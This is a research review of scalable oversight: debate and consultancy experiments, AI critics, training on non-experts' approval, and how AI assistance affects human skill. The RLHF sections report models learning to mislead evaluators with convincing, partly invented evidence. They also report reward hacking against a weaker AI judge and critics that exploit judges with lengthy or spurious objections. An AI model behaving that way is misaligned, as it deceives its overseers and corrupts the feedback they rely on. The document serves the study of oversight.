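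The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then tried to pick the right answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about equally well with or without the arguments. A one-turn debate was also among the forms of help that failed to improve the performance of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers.

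Longer debates between skilled people did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 from its debating team. They took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

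The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single consultant, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest.

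The most common reason judges made wrong decisions in consultancies was that they failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. Judges of debates missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of their wrong decisions, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

Judges' accuracy varied considerably. The better half were each right at least 90% of the time in debates, although none of them had read the stories. This suggests that skill at judging arguments matters even among judges who don't know the subject. Most participants had competitive debating experience, so typical raters may do worse.

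Replacing the human debaters with GPT-4 removed debate's advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at choosing useful quotations, and when it argued for a wrong answer, it was so unconvincing that judges were right 87% of the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also gave AI debaters a text hidden from the judge, but got better results. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges in the 2024 study benefited substantially from debate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

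The judges in these experiments lacked information rather than expertise. They needed no special training to understand quotations from science fiction stories, and they knew the quotations were genuine. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the whole text, so some of that advantage probably comes from finding the right passage. Michael and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for differences in reasoning skill.

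### Judges who already had an opinion

The story judges had no prior opinion about the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about it were true. The debaters and consultants were versions of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

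Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%, but people with mainstream beliefs lost more than 7 points while sceptics gained 5. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

The consultancy average combines two large, opposite effects. The researchers report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so one can calculate how often judges rejected each kind of advice. The table also gives the judges' sensitivity (*d′*). The debate figures count one side's position as the answer under review and rest on the assumption that judges are equally accurate whichever side is right.

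| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 61% | 38% | 0.58 |
| After consultancy | 37% | 16% | 0.67 |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 0.67 |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

Consultancy made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and barely improved their ability to tell when it was right. Debate did improve that ability, which overseers need.

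But if the rates in the table stayed the same, debate would lead to more right answers than consultancy only when the consultant is right less than about 70% of the time. The consultants were right only about half the time, by design. If they were right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time after consultancy and 70% after debate. Accepting every answer from the consultant would give 90%. With a more reliable AI, debate would still expose more errors, but someone has to decide whether that is worth the extra false alarms.

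Judges were also overconfident after both procedures. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

### Non-experts on unfamiliar topics

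The experiments Carro and colleagues published in October 2026 bear more directly on the problem of missing expertise. They involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, while others questioned a single consultant.

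Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is a weak result when guessing would give 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this group's results alone don't establish that judges were better than chance after a debate. If a developer used such judgements to train a model, about 42 in 100 would reward the wrong answer. The debate group also happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

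Other participants read the same kind of debate before discussing it with people or AI systems. Counting everyone's judgements from before any discussion gives a sample of about 320 people, whose accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59% after they read the debate. This is better evidence that debate helps, though 59% is still low.

One debate shows why judges found the task hard. The question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them and gave up. One AI said that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other said that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can settle that disagreement, but other judges had to guess which AI was making things up, because the researchers told participants not to look anything up and the debaters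 had no verified quotations to show them.

This may help explain why judges did so much worse than those who read genuine quotations from stories, although the studies differ in many other ways. It also suggests that judges would do better if they could check the disputed fact. Checking would work for Concorde, but a judge who looked up a disputed point in surgery might not understand what they found.

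Irving and colleagues had worried that people might judge arguments by whether they agreed with the conclusion. In this experiment, debate reduced the effect of wrong prior beliefs but did not remove it. Before the debate, participants also said whether they thought the technology in question existed. Among those who were wrong about that, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so most still answered incorrectly.

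Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. The questions were also simpler in structure than many that overseers of advanced AI would face. Neither this study nor those by Michael and Rahman compared specialists with lay people judging the same debates, so there is little direct evidence on how much domain expertise improves a judge's decisions.

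### Combining several judges

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might be more reliable than one judge. If each of three judges is right with probability *q* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*q*² − 2*q*³

When *q* is 57.6%, this gives about 61%. Carro and colleagues found something similar when, after the experiments, they sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in the study, but that is only two more groups.

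Under the same assumptions, a panel would need about 70 judges to reach 90%. However, real judges do not make independent errors. They read the same arguments and often share the same misconceptions. If a debate misleads most people, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Voting therefore helps most on questions where people make different mistakes.

People's accuracy did not improve when they discussed a debate in groups after reading it, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Their confidence did help to identify correct judgements. Among people who had read a debate, the most confident 28% of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of all judgements. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to a specialist, although one in four of those it acted on would still be wrong.

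### What happens with weaker AI judges

Researchers often use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge because it is cheaper and they can vary its ability. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other AI judges showed no clear change. The models already knew many of the answers, so these results may be weak evidence about human novices.

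Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second AI said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. Unlike the debaters in most earlier studies, neither AI had to defend an answer it considered wrong. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

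In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for example by working through a suggested counterexample. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once the critic had spoken. One of these judges verified 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. People similarly neglect tasks that automation seems to be handling. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat these two conditions for success as a hypothesis.

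A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models using an AI judge and found more value in an extra round. A deliberately weakened judge that saw a reply to the critique was nearly as accurate as the standard judge that saw no reply. Extra argument may make up for some weakness in the judge, at least during training. Such training also carries the risk that models learn to win over the judge.

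The best format may also depend on the judge's ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared conclusion. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but stronger ones did about 3% worse. The paper suggests that strong judges learn from the conflict, while weak ones find it hard to follow. A weak judge could also score well just by accepting a conclusion that both systems support, but it would then have no protection if both were wrong.

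### Written critiques and invented flaws

If one critique provides most of the benefit, an overseer may not need a full debate. OpenAI researchers explored this simpler option in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022), where a model pointed out flaws in summaries. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critiques helped people find flaws in both summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so progress in AI does not automatically make checking easier.

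A reviewer's skill should matter most when a critic invents flaws. Suppose an AI produces 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A critic finds the real flaw in 8 of the wrong answers but also invents a flaw in 18 of the 90 correct ones, so only 8 of its 26 objections are valid. The table shows what happens if reviewers reject an answer only when they accept the critic's objection.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
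|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Accepts every objection | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 80% |
| Novice, judges half the objections correctly | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 85% |
| Expert, judges 90% of the objections correctly | 7.2 of 10 | 1.8 of 90 | 95.4% |

In this invented example, the same critic makes the expert more accurate and the novice less accurate than someone who accepts every answer. The novice still catches four errors that such a person would miss, which may be worth nine false alarms if errors are dangerous. A critic that invented fewer flaws would help the novice more than the expert, because the expert already dismisses most of the invented ones.

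There is little direct evidence on whether skilled human reviewers benefit more from critiques. Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges support the idea indirectly, since only the judges that tested the critic's claims gained from them. Recchia and colleagues studied people, which makes their evidence closer, and found that giving freelancers a list of suggestions did not help them spot wrong answers.

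Skill should also matter when a critique misses the real flaw, just as the AI failed to mark cancers for the British breast-screening readers. Someone who knows where such work usually fails has a reason to keep looking, but a novice may assume the critique is complete.

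## What happens when a model is trained on non-experts' approval

An overseer's mistake does more damage when developers train a model on it. A rater who approves a wrong sentence about strawberries lets one error through, but if a developer then rewards the model for similar answers, the model will produce more of them. This can happen in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model that predicts people's grades, because errors that overseers can't see get the same reward as good work.

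### How a mostly accurate overseer can reward errors

In the earlier invented example, a novice with AI help rejected 8% of correct answers and caught 15% of wrong ones. That 15% is an average over errors that vary in how hard they are to spot. Suppose a model's answers are either correct but plain or wrong but convincing, and at first 90% are correct. The novice catches only 5% of the convincing errors, while an expert catches 60% of them and rejects 5% of the correct answers.

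Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each style's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Approves correct, plain answers | 92% | 95% |
| Approves wrong, convincing answers | 95% | 40% |
| Overseer's accuracy before training | 83.3% | 91.5% |
| Wrong answers after 3 rounds | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Wrong answers after 69 rounds | 50% | almost none |

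The novice is initially right 83% of the time, but they approve the wrong style slightly more often, so training on their feedback reinforces it. By round 69, half the model's answers are wrong and the novice's accuracy has fallen to about 48%, although they judge exactly as before. Their approval rate has risen from 92.3% to 93.5%, so a developer who tracked approval would think the model had improved a little.

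Feedback favours the correct style only if the overseer catches the wrong style more often than they falsely flag the correct one. Average accuracy can hide a failure to meet this condition, because it mostly reflects how the overseer treats correct answers, which are more common. The novice's overall catch rate of 15% also hides it, since it is well above the 8% false alarm rate. But a wrong style that novices prefer to the correct one can start out rare, and training makes the errors that people miss more common.

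### The first test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to choose between two answers. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its choice. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

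The training rewards imitated human approval. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and another on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
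|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the share of these that evaluators caught fell by 18 to 24 percentage points. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

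The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding simulated approval caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

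All the evaluators had experience with the kind of task they judged, and the study did not compare them with people who had greater or lesser expertise. The results are therefore evidence about competent people in a hurry. Novices might do worse, but the experiment can't show by how much.

### A dispute over the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) argues that flaws in the training code produced much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score an answer only on how it sounded. In the programming task, the training code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

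Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on chatbot users' preferences, but used full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they withheld most of the text again but kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original decline, and they did not test which of the other changes stopped it. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two versions. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

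A reward model that never sees the passage is much like an overseer who doesn't know the subject, so that part of the setup may fairly represent novice oversight. The shortened passages are harder to defend, because scalable oversight is about models that know more than their overseers, and such a model can often earn approval by being right. The model in the original experiment mostly couldn't, so persuasion was almost the only way it could improve its score. The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly approval and correctness diverge when the model is able to do the task.

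### Training against a weaker AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues used a task that the model could learn. A Gemini model solved competition-style maths problems, and a smaller Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout, judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers had the answers but used them only to measure accuracy, since an overseer who had an answer key wouldn't need a judge.

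The judge's approval rose throughout training. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a failure known as *reward hacking*. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though only the solutions had changed. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the hacking began sooner. Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to varying the overseer's expertise, though the overseer was an AI.

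A developer with no answer key could not have seen when accuracy peaked, so could have stopped training at the right moment only by luck. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues more broadly against training on a model's verdicts about answers it has seen, because those verdicts don't reliably reflect whether the answers are correct.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which argued against each solution and received a reward when the judge rejected that solution. Early attempts to train debaters had failed to make evaluators significantly more accurate, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. In the maths experiment, adding the critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.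 Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the small gain to a developer who can't measure accuracy.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Training also rewards a critic for winning, whether or not its objections are valid. In preliminary runs of the maths experiment, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions did not stop it from learning to quibble.

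Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on easier maths problems. The solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge by raising spurious objections. This may be acceptable if the developer discards the critic. But if people later use the critic to check answers, novices would be the least able to dismiss the flaws it invents.

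Human judges can be influenced in similar ways. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that persuasive styles shifted 369 people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had selected debates in which the style changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

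Elasky and colleagues examined the verdicts that debate would supply for training, but did not train a model on them. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it reduced the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. They consider this the more valuable kind of improvement, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

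But the rewards withheld from correct answers can also determine which style training favours. If the novice in the example approved 98% of correct answers instead of 92%, the correct style would become more common, even though the novice would still approve 95% of the convincing errors. An overseer who can't learn to spot an error might still improve the training signal by learning to recognise good work that looks plain.

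A critic may not help a very weak judge. Elasky and colleagues' *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of the same research updated in June 2026 with a maths task, reports that debate helped only judges whose ability was above a certain threshold.

### Why random errors do less harm than shared ones

Imperfect feedback can still teach a model a great deal. According to Elasky and colleagues, Burns and colleagues (2023) showed that supervision from a weak model can bring out a stronger model's abilities, which is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The strong model may already be able to tell good answers from bad, in which case the labels only have to indicate what the task is. Lang and colleagues (2025) later combined this approach with debate by training the weak supervisor on material from strong debaters.

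The maths experiment gives some support to the optimistic view. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems, but the model trained on its verdicts reached 72.6% before its performance declined. A model can therefore outperform its overseer, at least for a while. This may be partly because the judge was better at checking solutions than at producing them.

The effect of training also depends on what kind of mistakes the overseer makes. Suppose another overseer knows the subject perfectly but carelessly enters the wrong verdict on 30% of answers at random, approving 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 70%, compared with the novice's 83%, yet after three rounds of training on their feedback only 0.9% of the model's answers would be wrong, which is almost as good as the result with the expert. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy alone would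 pick the novice, whose feedback makes the model worse.

This happens because a reward model learns to predict the overseer's verdicts. Before training, correctness matches 70% of the careless overseer's verdicts, compared with 66% for predicting approval every time, and nothing else about an answer predicts the random mistakes. For the novice, correctness matches 83.3% of the verdicts, but predicting approval every time matches 92.3%, and a reward model would do better still by learning what convinces a novice. More verdicts from the careless overseer would help the random mistakes cancel out, while more from the novice would make the model better at predicting what convinces a novice.

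Novices are likely to make similar mistakes because they tend to lack the same knowledge and use the same shortcuts. The lay people in the melanoma experiment had all just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so an explanation that cited asymmetry could mislead many of them about the same harmless mole. A model that learned to exploit such a shortcut could do so with every mole.

Kenton and colleagues found signs that such shortcuts spread easily. When they trained models on a fifth of the original problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at maths did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If so, training on a fairly small number of exploitable questions could affect how a model behaves on many others.

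Adding overseers helps less when they share a weakness. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and proposed diverse juries as a remedy. Carro and colleagues' own experiments with AI judges offer some support for this. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When seven judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse judges also had different assigned personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Nobody has yet run a similar test with human panels that differ in domain expertise.

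## How using AI changes the overseer's own skill

Practice with feedback builds an overseer's skill, which may be why the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' later experiments did better. But when an AI does the work for overseers, they lose that practice.

Discussions of how AI can harm an overseer's skill often conflate three claims: that experts lose skills they have, that beginners never acquire them, and that people stop trying. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets a strict standard for loss of skill, under which people who no longer have AI must make worse decisions than they would have made had they never used it. A drop in performance over time is not enough, because their cases and workload may also have changed.

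### Whether experts lose skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which they used on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI's introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

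The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the original rate of 28.4%. In an earlier trial, the same AI raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original rate to 34%. The doctors may have become less careful even when using the AI, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

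*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that the study's secondary measures did not decline significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That decline was proportionally about as large as the main measure's and narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more dangerous, did not change.

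Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed by thirteen doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no different from their first.

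Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their detection even when it was on. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss, because the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points.

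Using AI may even improve some experts' skills. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites research showing that pilots in automated cockpits lose flying skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigation. In medicine, Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI had eroded doctors' skills and found only the Polish study.

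### Whether beginners fail to learn

Randomised experiments have tested the effect on beginners. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took a closed-book exam on similar problems.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others could also use "GPT Base", a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

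Students without AI scored 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised scores by 14 points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam, students who had practised without AI scored 32%. Those who had used GPT Tutor did about the same, while those who had used GPT Base scored 5 points lower, a relative drop of 17%.

Bastani and colleagues think students who used GPT Base learned less because they used it as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, but the researchers compared its error rate on each practice problem with students' results on the matching exam problem and concluded that its mistakes were not the main cause. Students who used it did not realise that they had learned less.

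Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. This half did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI.

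The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and diagnose errors in code. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors and had to work out the causes themselves, while those with AI had run into a median of one. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of coding experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the AI.

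| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

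These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The last row should still concern anyone who designs AI assistance for overseers, because such assistance leads people to ask an AI whether a piece of work is right. The four participants in that row were also the slowest.

Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead. Students with AI had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The gains faded among those who had the AI write for them, but only 9% of AI users did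 this.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, while Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible. The tests also measured different things. Knowing the facts about gene editing could help an overseer notice an odd claim, but confirming an error often takes the kind of skill that the maths exam and the debugging questions tested.

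### Whether people stop trying

An overseer may also keep the necessary knowledge but become less willing to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, with three online experiments on 1,222 people. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with a GPT-5 assistant that they could ask for the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

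| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying. When they repeated the experiment, they screened people using problems that everyone had to solve alone. The gap in solved problems shrank, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

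Skipping doesn't account for all of the lower scores. People who had used AI solved 83% of the reading problems they attempted, while the others solved 90%. The evidence that people did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up. Some may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, and the experiments tested them only minutes afterward.

In the repeat, too, how well people did later seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. Of those with AI, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the screening problems, but they may have differed in motivation. Participants who had the AI but ignored it did best, solving 89%.

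*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment that varied the cost of asking AI for help. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had AI. The amount of reasoning people did themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help.

### Effects over weeks and years

Few studies follow people for longer. A four-week fact-checking study by Rani and colleagues, described by Trattner, is the closest to oversight. Participants judged items better with AI, but their accuracy before receiving its help did not measurably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group that practised without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom.

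Trattner also reports that Strömberg and colleagues analysed 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell, with longer-term losses on entrance exams. The students chose when to start using AI, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed nearly three years of data from a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT's release and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

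Other results are neutral or positive. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people in a decision-making task while it was available and left no detectable gain or loss afterwards. According to *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), Gu and Yan combined 19 studies and found that generative AI improved academic performance on average, though results varied widely.

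The claim about beginners has the best support of the three. Randomised experiments in school maths and programming found that people learned less when an AI would do the work for them, although Contractor and Reyes show that this is not inevitable. The evidence on persistence also comes from randomised experiments, but they covered only minutes and came mainly from one team. The claim that AI erodes experts' skill rests largely on one disputed study and a comparison with pilots.

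### Why a past test of expertise can mislead

If skill can change, an overseer's test results may go out of date. In the earlier model of how people notice errors, the expert caught 65% of errors and could confirm 90% of the ones they suspected. If lack of practice at debugging lowered that 90% to 70% and changed nothing else, the catch rate would fall to 50%.

An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice if its overseer became worse at catching the AI's errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a 15-point fall in the share of errors caught lowers overall accuracy by only 0.75 points. An improvement in the AI over the same period could easily hide that loss, so the overseer might seem to be getting better while catching a smaller share of the errors.

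AI assistance also makes it harder to identify future experts. Both AI tutors in the Turkish school narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but not on the exam. A manager who chose overseers by the quality of their AI-assisted work could likewise mistake the AI's help for the person's own skill.

A scheme that depends on experts needs new ones as the old ones leave. Suppose an organisation has 100 expert reviewers, loses 10 a year, and takes five years to train a replacement. If AI takes over the tasks new trainees used to learn from, people already close to finishing their training will fill the gaps at first. By the time the shortage is obvious, the organisation will have to restore the old training and wait another five years for the first new expert. Sandwiching experiments also need a continuing supply of experts to grade the results.

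### Ways to preserve skill

Limiting an AI to hints is the best-tested remedy. In the Turkish school, it removed the harm, but students did no better than those who had practised with books and notes. The hint-giving AI, GPT Tutor, also had the correct solutions, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the benefit came from withholding answers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a larger benefit from AI-written maths hints. Its 274 participants were split between several conditions, and those with AI hints gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help.

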